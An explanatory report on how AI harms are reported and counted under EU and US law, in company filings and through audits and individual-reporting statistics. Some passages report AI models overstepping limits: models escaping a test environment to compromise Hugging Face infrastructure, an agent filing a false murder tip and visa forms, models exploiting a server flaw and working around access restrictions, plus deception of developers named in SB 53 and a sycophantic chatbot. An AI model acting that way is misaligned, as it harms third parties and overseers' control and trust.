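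## Harms that no one has a duty to report

Someone at a company may well add up the small overcharges, or read six months of one user's conversations, and find a harm that nobody outside the company knows about. The company has to report it only if it falls under one of the few laws that require reporting, each of which has a short list of reportable events. These are mainly deaths, serious injuries, large-scale damage and breaches of certain rights, so many of the harms described so far would not be included.

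### What the European Union counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises the market. As Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

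- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, a provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it. It has 10 days if someone may have died, and two if the breach is widespread or critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider must also investigate, and if it fails to report, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A report would meet all three conditions for registering a harm, because it ties the harm to a system and goes to an authority that can order a recall.

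Breaches of fundamental rights matter most in hiring, credit and benefits, where bad decisions rarely kill anyone or destroy anything. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 interprets the definition of a serious incident broadly. An indirect link between the system and the harm is enough, so a provider would have to report a wrong medical analysis that hurt a patient only because a doctor relied on it. The draft's other examples include a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment and a selection procedure that discriminates against qualified applicants. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the malfunction can be as ordinary as a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy, but it must still lead to one of the four outcomes.

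Providers can't yet rely on this reading. A flawed credit score doesn't necessarily breach any law on fundamental rights, so the loan example seems to go further than the Act's wording. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. The Commission took comments on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

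The Article 73 reporting duty was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so providers of hiring, credit and benefit systems will probably not have to report anything under it until December 2027.

Even a willing provider can report only the incidents it knows about. The maker of a hiring model may see the model's scores but not which rejected applicants were qualified, and the applicants seldom know enough to complain. Reports also go to authorities, not to the public, so an applicant who suspects a problem with a hiring tool could not look up whether its maker had ever reported one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) nevertheless lists transparency among the purposes of the reporting duty.

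Article 55 of the Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has already had some effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one of future incidents. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

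### American laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

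- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

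A "catastrophic risk" is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A single death can be reportable, but only if stolen or altered weights or a loss of control caused it.

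The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report, and the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

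If Australia's Robodebt scheme had been three times as large, it would have collected more than $1 billion in unlawful debts. Neither state law would have required anyone to report it, because it used no frontier model and collected the money through hundreds of thousands of separate demands rather than in a single incident.

### Three ordinary harms under each rule

Suppose a hiring model rejects qualified applicants because of their age, a fixed formula wrongly calculates that a woman owes $6,500 in benefit repayments, and a chatbot reinforces a man's delusions for months until he spends a week in hospital.

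| Harm | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age discrimination by a hiring model | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply, if the provider learns of it | No | No |
| False debt from a fixed formula | No | No | No |
| Delusions that a chatbot encouraged | Not under Article 73; perhaps under Article 55 | No | No |

The hiring model clearly qualifies for reporting in Europe, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and EU law prohibits age discrimination at work. The false debt doesn't qualify, whatever its size, because the Act doesn't treat a fixed formula as AI.

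The chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify. A week in hospital plausibly counts as serious harm to health, but a general chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 doesn't apply. Article 55 might, if the underlying model poses systemic risk and the company accepts that the conversations led to the illness. A company may strongly dispute that link, as the lawsuits over suicides and delusions show. Under the California and New York laws, one man's hospital stay is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot flattering its user doesn't clearly count as a loss of control.

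Supporters of the state laws can reply that legislators were addressing a different problem, and that a duty to report mass-casualty events works best if officials don't also receive a flood of complaints about hiring software. Older laws also cover some ordinary harm. American makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, and in 2021 the federal road-safety regulator began requiring reports of certain crashes that involve automated driving. These duties are important, but they apply to products that can physically hurt people. No comparable American rule requires a company to report that its software wrongly turned away 10,000 applicants.

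### A false tip about a murder

Some events reach the public only because a company decides to disclose them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model had no information about an unsolved murder but filled in a form indicating that it might, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

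CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The tip probably did little damage, since it didn't change the investigation. But a tip that got past the spam filter and named a real person could have sent detectives to that person's home. The police also objected on behalf of "real victims, grieving families".

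The website had the tip on file from the first day, but nothing in the file linked it to an AI system. Only Anthropic could make that link, and none of the three laws appears to have required the company to do so. The event led to none of the EU's four outcomes and fell far below California's thresholds.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after the company told the police. It describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Its report did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons,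 but without the names, outsiders can't check the judgement about impact in most of the cases.

The White House's AI task force has since demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, and called this "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). The demand came after Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. It seems to cover the Philadelphia tip, although its legal force is unclear. It would not cover a hiring model that ranks people as its maker intended.

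### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have a broader duty to describe their material risks in filings to the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they may be liable if they mislead investors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares, a test known as financial materiality. Under a different test, impact materiality, a company would also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything.

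Suppose a vendor's model wrongly rejects 10,000 older applicants who never find out. The harm has impact materiality from the start. It becomes financially material only if applicants sue, customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine, and the resulting losses are large for that company.

Defenders of financial materiality argue that the two tests eventually require much the same disclosures. People harmed by a company sue it or stop buying from it, and governments fine it. Investors then have reason to care about the harm, so the company has to disclose it. If this is right, a separate duty to report harm done to outsiders would add little.

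Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Whose Risks Count?*. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one of these incidents. They sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as unfair discrimination or false information.

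The researchers could compare an incident with a company's filings only if there was one filing from before the incident and one from after it, which left 1,901 incidents. For each, they checked whether the filings in force when the incident began named its type of risk, and whether the next regular filing did. They also counted an incident as disclosed if the company reported it directly in a special filing made between regular ones.

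| | Risk type named beforehand | Risk type not named beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Named afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not named afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show how the match works. A student asked Google's chatbot Gemini for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Alphabet had warned in its annual filing that its AI work might involve "harmful content", and it repeated the warning in the next one, so the incident is one of the 845. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not name a risk to the supply of public information in either filing, so this incident is one of the 950.

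In the Turkish case, the sites lost traffic that their income depended on, and readers lost easy access to independent reporting. Whatever Google's reasons were, these were harms. They may not have been wrongs, since some sites lose visitors whenever a search engine changes its rankings, and no site has a right to its old position. Few readers would notice that an article had stopped appearing in their results, so they would struggle to complain. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess their effects on media freedom, but only within the EU, and Turkey isn't a member.

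### Which harms the filings leave out

Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as a car crashing on autopilot or a chatbot giving false information. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, in which AI damages the supply of public information, spreads propaganda, enables mass surveillance or concentrates power. Of the 169 incidents in this second group, 165 belonged to types of risk that the companies had named neither before nor after the incident.

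Companies were also less likely to name the type of risk when the harm was wider. They failed to name it in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Filings named the right risk for 383 incidents involving an AI failure, but for 245 of these the relevant passages described no victim other than the company.

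Coverage has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unnamed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so the overall figure of one half understates what companies disclose today. For discrimination and toxic content that demean groups of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96% over the same periods.

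A company can name a type of risk without reporting an event. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When they had already named the risk behind an incident in a filing, they usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Meta's next filing added a reference to users of AI agents but did not acknowledge that the risk had already led to harm.

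### How far the matching can be trusted

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all the incidents and filing passages, and a smaller model relabelled a sample. A person also labelled 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. Agreement between Opus and the person, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages. That is good agreement, but 100 is a small sample of 9,001, and kappa can't show whether the person and Opus made the same mistakes.

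The broad types of risk make the companies look more forthcoming than they were. Two models rechecked 94 incidents that counted as covered, and each classified the filing as describing the kind of harm in 89 of them. But in nearly half of those matches, the filing contained only a general sentence about the company's AI. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up, although it would give investors little information and Bing users even less.

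The 2% figure is more sensitive to how the researchers drew the categories. When they merged the 24 types into seven, the share of social system harms that went unnamed fell from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information, because both belong to the same broad category. When they counted any mention of an AI harm as a warning, the share fell to 33%, compared with 20% for system failures. The gap appears in every version of the test, but its size depends heavily on the categories. The narrower categories seem fairer here, because a warning that a chatbot may make mistakes would not have prepared anyone for the loss of Turkish news traffic.

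The results also describe a few very large American companies better than the AI industry as a whole. Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, and five companies account for 76% of the incidents that could be matched to a filer. OpenAI, which was not an SEC registrant, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse, such as scams with faked videos, makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody could identify whose system the culprits had used.

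None of this shows that a company broke the law. Whether an incident is material depends on the company's whole business, and an incident can hurt someone badly without affecting the share price.

### Does the harm come back to the company?

Part of the pattern fits the argument that companies report risks more often when they could be held liable for them. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, and the filings covered fewer than half of those incidents, but a far larger share than they did of harms to social systems. No one can easily sue over a general decline in the quality of public information, and companies almost never mention it. Fraud also fits, because scams run through Facebook advertisements mostly cost the victims, since American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, and the filings didn't name the risk in 42%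 of fraud incidents.

But companies seldom added a risk to their filings after an incident of their own, as they should have if harming people regularly had consequences for them. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to name a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year after that company had an incident of the same type. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been out for a full year. Companies seem to have responded much more to general concern about AI than to the harm their own systems had done to people.

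Defenders of the argument could fairly object that the study didn't wait long enough. It checked only the next regular filing, which may come within three months, while a lawsuit can take years. The Workday lawsuit, for example, is in its fourth year. The study would count a company that added the risk two years after an incident as never having named it. The short wait could explain many of the missing cases of discrimination, but not the missing social system harms, because no more than 2% of companies were naming those risks at any point up to September 2026, a decade after the earliest incidents.

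Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A company that stayed silent may have lost nothing, or it may have hidden a loss. The researchers think the contrast with discrimination and privacy suggests that silent companies lost nothing, which is plausible but unproven.

A company will also probably pay for only part of the harm its system causes, partly because most victims never make a claim. In the earlier invented example, a system injured 10,000 people and 15 complaints reached the right office. If each person had lost $1,000 and the company repaid all 15 complainants in full, it would pay $15,000 for $10 million of harm.

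Whether a loss is financially material also depends on the size of the company. If a company repaid all 10,000 people the full $10 million, the repayment would be a fifth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but only about 0.003% for one that takes in $300 billion, which a reasonable investor would ignore. Financial materiality therefore requires the least from the largest companies, whose systems also reach the most people.

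### The warehouse robot

An accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey in December 2018 illustrates the effect of size. An automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent and released its concentrated pepper extract. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more needed treatment at the scene. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual filings before and after the accident. Across the study, Amazon had named the relevant type of risk beforehand in only 8 of 150 incidents.

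A review of the machine's output would not have shown much either. Such reviews typically count the items a machine moves correctly and those it drops or damages, so this can would have counted as one damaged item. A bias audit or an accuracy test would have had nothing to measure, because the workers weren't the machine's users and it made no decision about them.

The injuries were still recorded. American employers have to report a worker's admission to hospital to the safety regulator within 24 hours, and officials investigated the accident and blamed the machine. Lawmakers wrote this reporting duty for workplaces, without AI in mind, and it applies whether or not an investor would care about the injury. People can't count on such a specific duty if they live near a warehouse or a data centre, or if a system makes their work faster and more exhausting without sending them to hospital.

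### Making companies report harm to others

Allmendinger and colleagues favour adding impact materiality to disclosure rules, so that companies would report their significant effects on society and the environment. The EU already requires this of some large companies. But none of the ten topics in its reporting standards is specific to AI, and companies are less likely to treat harm to surrounding communities as material than harm to workers or customers. Companies would also still decide which harms matter, the same weakness that lets New York employers exempt their hiring tools from audits.

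Their other proposal is to make harm expensive enough for companies that existing rules require them to disclose it as a financial risk. Regulators can do this in some areas. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6%. Such pressure has changed companies' behaviour before. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. But regulators can fine a company only for harms they have found, so fines do more to encourage companies to report known harms than to uncover hidden ones.

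American mining law offers a simpler model. Since 2010, mine operators have had to include specified safety violations and deaths in their financial filings, whether or not an investor would consider them important, and injuries fell after the rule took effect. Lawmakers could write a similar list for AI that included injuries, findings of discrimination by a court or regulator, and decisions that a company reversed in large numbers. Each is a dated event that a company can count and an outsider can check. An entry for the Turkish news sites would be much harder to define, because Google changes its rankings constantly and no single change has to break a rule.

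## How missed harms are found and counted

A duty to report a harm helps only after someone has found it, and that person often works outside the organisation responsible. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

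### What the 5% measures

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories. A failure that a company catches and quietly fixes seldom gets into it. Suppose internal monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 harms, but only five of those become public, while 95 of the other 100 do. The database would then contain 100 harms, and internal monitoring would have detected 5% of them, even though it caught 90% of all harms. The 5% therefore measures internal monitoring's share of the harms that become public. It doesn't measure how well companies monitor their systems, a limitation that Mumtaz and colleagues partly acknowledge.

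Their other results are weaker. They compared each incident with the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework, mostly by using software to search the reports for keywords about matters such as recalls or investigations. In 77.1% of incidents they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. But that duty does not yet apply to hiring, credit or benefit systems, and a news story about a wrongful rejection would rarely mention the company's monitoring. They also found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6% of incidents, but companies don't have to publish those assessments. The researchers say missing evidence isn't the same as a violation, yet they list these safeguards as "absent" in their recommendations.

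The study rated 87.5% of the incidents detected by internal monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular because the study counted the way an incident came to light as one sign of compliance, so internally detected incidents were bound to score better.

Other incident collections have similar gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers AI-related headlines from around the world, and a volunteer-run repository called AIAAIC also relies mainly on the press. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such collections record separate events involving any AI system, often deliberate misuse, and so allow little more than rough counts by type. They can prove that a kind of harm happens, but not how often. A driver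 whom an app underpays by $2 a trip will probably never appear in one.

### Estimating what no list contains

Researchers can use two lists of harmed people to estimate how many others appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish carry a mark. People who appear on both lists are the equivalent of marked fish in the second catch.

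Suppose lawyers have a list of 200 people whom a benefits system wrongly accused, a charity has a separate list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The lawyers have found 30 of the charity's 150 people, or 20%. If they have found the same share of everyone, their 200 people are 20% of the total, which must be about 1,000. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people with $m$ in common, the estimate is

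$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

The two lists name 320 different people (200 + 150 − 30), which leaves about 680 whom nobody has found. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 700 to 1,300.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the lawyers and the charity both found many of their people through the same newspaper articles, someone in an article would probably be on both lists, and the overlap would be larger than the formula assumes.

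| Overlap between the lists | Estimated total | Estimated number nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people | 2,000 | 1,665 |
| 30 people | 1,000 | 680 |
| 60 people | 500 | 210 |

If the true total is 1,000 and shared press coverage raises the overlap to 60, the estimate is only 500. Comparing two incident databases that both draw on the news would produce this kind of underestimate. The estimate can also be too high because the overlap is too small, for instance if the charity turns away people who already have a lawyer, or if researchers fail to notice that two entries describe the same person.

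Capture-recapture also can't count people who could never appear on either list. If 600 of the 1,000 never learned that a system had accused them, both lists can include only the other 400. Lists of 200 and 150 would then share about 75 people, and the formula would give 400. For harms that victims can't recognise, the estimate is therefore a minimum at best.

### Taking a random sample of closed cases

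An organisation that has kept its files can estimate how many of its decisions were wrong by choosing closed cases at random and having independent reviewers decide them again. Suppose an agency has 50,000 closed cases, and reviewers find that 24 of 400 were wrong, or 6%. The agency can estimate that about 3,000 of the 50,000 decisions were wrong, with a likely range of roughly 1,800 to 4,200. At two hours a case, the review would take 800 hours, about half a year's work for one person.

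Random samples are particularly good at finding errors that an agency has recorded as the person's own fault, because nobody has to complain first. Michigan's review of its fraud findings reversed about 44,000 that people had never appealed, although the review wasn't a random sample. A random sample also gives an error rate, which a collection of complaints or news stories can't.

Even if the reviewers find no mistakes in 400 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 375 of the 50,000 decisions. A serious harm that affects one person in 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of appearing in such a sample. People who have no file, such as those whom a recruiting tool never invited to apply, can't appear in it at all. The reviewers also need better evidence than the original decision-makers had, or they will repeat their mistakes.

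### Records requests, reporters and lawsuits

Sampling requires the organisation's cooperation. Without it, outsiders often begin by establishing that a system exists. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, traces 40 campaigns against algorithms and gives several examples. Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction program for more than a year before the public learned of it from a report. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods it would police this way. Other requests revealed that the company PredPol had contracts for similar software with dozens of American cities, many of which had not disclosed them.

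Records requests and journalism can uncover systems that were never reviewed, along with harms that officials know about but haven't made public. A request is easy to file, but it can take months of argument and produce only some of the documents. Records laws mostly apply to public bodies, so a private employer can ignore a request. Reporters can investigate companies too, but they need a story that readers will follow, so they are more likely to find one family with a devastating debt than a million people who each lost $26.

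A lawsuit can force either kind of organisation to hand over internal documents, but it is by far the most expensive of these methods. Lawyers who challenged Idaho's algorithm for setting home care budgets spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, as Johnson and colleagues report. At an assumed $300 an hour, that time alone would be worth $600,000. Few people could afford this for a wrongly rejected job application, so lawsuits tend to reveal large individual losses, or smaller ones that a court lets many people pursue together. Lawsuits are also a poor way to count harms, because companies often settle before a court decides what happened, and when a court rules that a system was unlawful, it doesn't state how many people were hurt. In a settlement over cuts to home care in Arkansas, the state paid $460,000 to three people, while hundreds of others in a similar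 position received nothing.

### Audits by the people affected

Users and communities can sometimes collect the evidence themselves. When Missouri planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in its assessment for 1,200 patients and estimate how it would affect them. They could do this before anyone lost care because the state had announced its plans.

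In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to use a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate number of the videos they flagged, and people in non-English-speaking countries seemed to be worst affected, a pattern no single viewer could have seen. A similar tool, FairFare, pools data on what ride-hailing drivers earn. Dai and colleagues say it has helped drivers organise and has influenced legislation.

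These audits suit harms that people can feel but can't prove alone. They take volunteers' time, and somebody has to maintain the software. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay, no longer exists. People with bad experiences may also be more likely to volunteer, so the share of volunteers who report a problem can't be taken as the share of all users who have it.

Affected people may also think of harms that an auditor wouldn't look for. In the workshop that Pranav and colleagues organised, one group considered the workers who label hateful messages to train moderation software. Queer workers may have to read abuse of people like themselves all day. No test of the finished software would reveal this harm, because it occurs during development. The groups reached similar conclusions about where harms originate, but this agreement is weak evidence because they all used the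 same worksheet.

Finding a harm doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They concluded that audits fairly rarely lead to results such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule. Auditors also risk retaliation from companies they examine without a contract.

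### Adding up individual reports

An audit of this kind usually ends when its funding runs out. Dai and colleagues propose a more permanent process, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience at any time, and an administrator would look for patterns across the reports. The administrator could be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. The administrator would decide in advance what pattern would make it act.

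Two American databases use the reports they collect differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but the bureau concentrates on resolving individual complaints. Officials who run the vaccine database VAERS instead check whether a side effect appears unusually often across all the reports. The researchers know of no public system like VAERS in mainstream use for AI.

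Likes and reposts on social media sometimes happen to show how many people have the same complaint. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is partly why OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update so quickly. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable response. The researchers concede that the delusions were also harder to fix than a faulty update.

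In a companion paper, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out a statistical test that can run while reports are still coming in. It has four steps:

1. The administrator lists the groups to watch, such as women over 55, and works out each group's share of everyone who has dealt with the system.
2. It decides how over-represented a group would have to be among the reports to cause concern. This factor is called $\beta$.
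3. After every report, it updates a score for each group.
4. If a group's score passes a set threshold, the administrator investigates.

The administrator looks for evidence that a group's share of the reports, $\mu$, is more than $\beta$ times its share of the population, $\mu^0$.

One version of the score works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and $\beta$ is 1.5, so the administrator wants to know whether the group files more than 15% of the reports. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the group does. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share is exactly 15%, the bet is fair, because on average the money stays the same:

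$$0.15 \times 1.85 + 0.85 \times 0.85 = 1$$

Someone who makes only fair bets, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning $1 into $200. An administrator who watches 20 groups and waits for one of them to reach $200 therefore has at most a 20 in 200 chance, or 10%, of ever raising a false alarm. This holds however often it checks, whereas an ordinary significance test becomes less reliable each time someone looks at the results early. If the group is really filing 30% of the reports, the money should reach $200 after about 75 of them. (The researchers adjust the size of the bet as reports arrive, but the principle is the same.)

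### From more reports to more harm

A group can send more reports because the system harms it more or because its members are more willing to report. Let $b$ be the number of reports the group sends per harm, divided by the average for everyone. If the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least $\beta$, its rate of harm is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. If the administrator finds that the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and can assume that $b$ is no more than 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

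A wrong assumption about $b$ can make the less harmed group look like the more harmed one. In the earlier example, a system harmed 1,000 people in one group, who sent 50 complaints, and 5,000 in another, who sent 25. If the groups are the same size, the first is half the population but sends two-thirds of the complaints, or 1.33 times its share. Its harmed members are four times as likely to complain as the average harmed person, so its actual rate of harm is 1.33/4, or a third of the average. An administrator who assumed that both groups were equally willing to complain would conclude that the first is harmed more than average, and couldn't work out the factor of four from the complaints alone.

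Dai and colleagues tried the test on past vaccine reports. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. The researchers ran the test on myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them in 2021, tracking 29 groups defined by age and sex. With $\beta$ set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The researchers think the test might have found the risk sooner than it was found at the time. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while officials in 2021 first had to learn of it from doctors' case reports.

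Their second trial was harder and closer to the decisions that AI systems make. It used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders, divided into 115 groups by age, race and sex. The researchers looked for groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. Nobody had reported such refusals, so they simulated the reports. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who the researchers assumed would report. The groups it flagged had on average suffered such refusals at 1.65 to 1.7 times the overall rate. With $\beta$ at 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

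One of the quicker alternatives failed badly in one setting, where the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report. The groups it flagged had suffered harm at only 1.05 times the average rate, so most of those alarms were useless. The trials show that the method can work if enough people report and their reports are somewhat related to the harm. Neither trial involved a live AI system, so they didn't test whether people would report.

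The test would also miss a system that harms every group equally, because no group would be over-represented. An administrator could instead look for a sudden rise in the total number of reports. To report a harm, people would still have to suspect that something was wrong, but they wouldn't need to know about anyone else's experience.

### False alarms, organised campaigns and privacy

Companies could reasonably worry about false alarms. Even with a 10% limit on false alarms, a regulator that tested 1,000 systems in which no group was over-represented could get up to 100 of them. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, not a penalty. The regulator could, for example, have reviewers check a random sample of the flagged group's cases, which would take a few hundred hours.

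Organised campaigns are a more serious threat. In the betting example, nine fake reports in a row at the start would turn $1 into $254 and set off the alarm. A company could also try to keep the alarm from going off by encouraging everyone outside the group to report trivial problems, since each of those reports shrinks the money by 15%. The statistical guarantee covers neither case, because it assumes that reports arrive independently. Dai and colleagues accept that people may try to game a reporting system, and compare this to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product.

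Checking that each reporter dealt with the system would make both kinds of cheating harder, but it could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may fear for her job, and a report about a chatbot may contain the user's medical history. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring a one-time code on every decision letter, which would prove that the reporter had received a decision without revealing her name. The fairness test needs only the reporter's group, so the administrator wouldn't have to collect other details until it investigated. The codes wouldn't work for people who never receive a letter, or for a family reporting what a chatbot did to a relative. Reporters in very small groups could also still be identified, since "women over 65 of a particular ethnicity who applied in May" may describe one person.

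### Evaluators with access to the company

Outsiders can see some evidence only if the company that holds it gives them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. The company gave six of them equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

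The terms of publication determine how useful embedded assessments are. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

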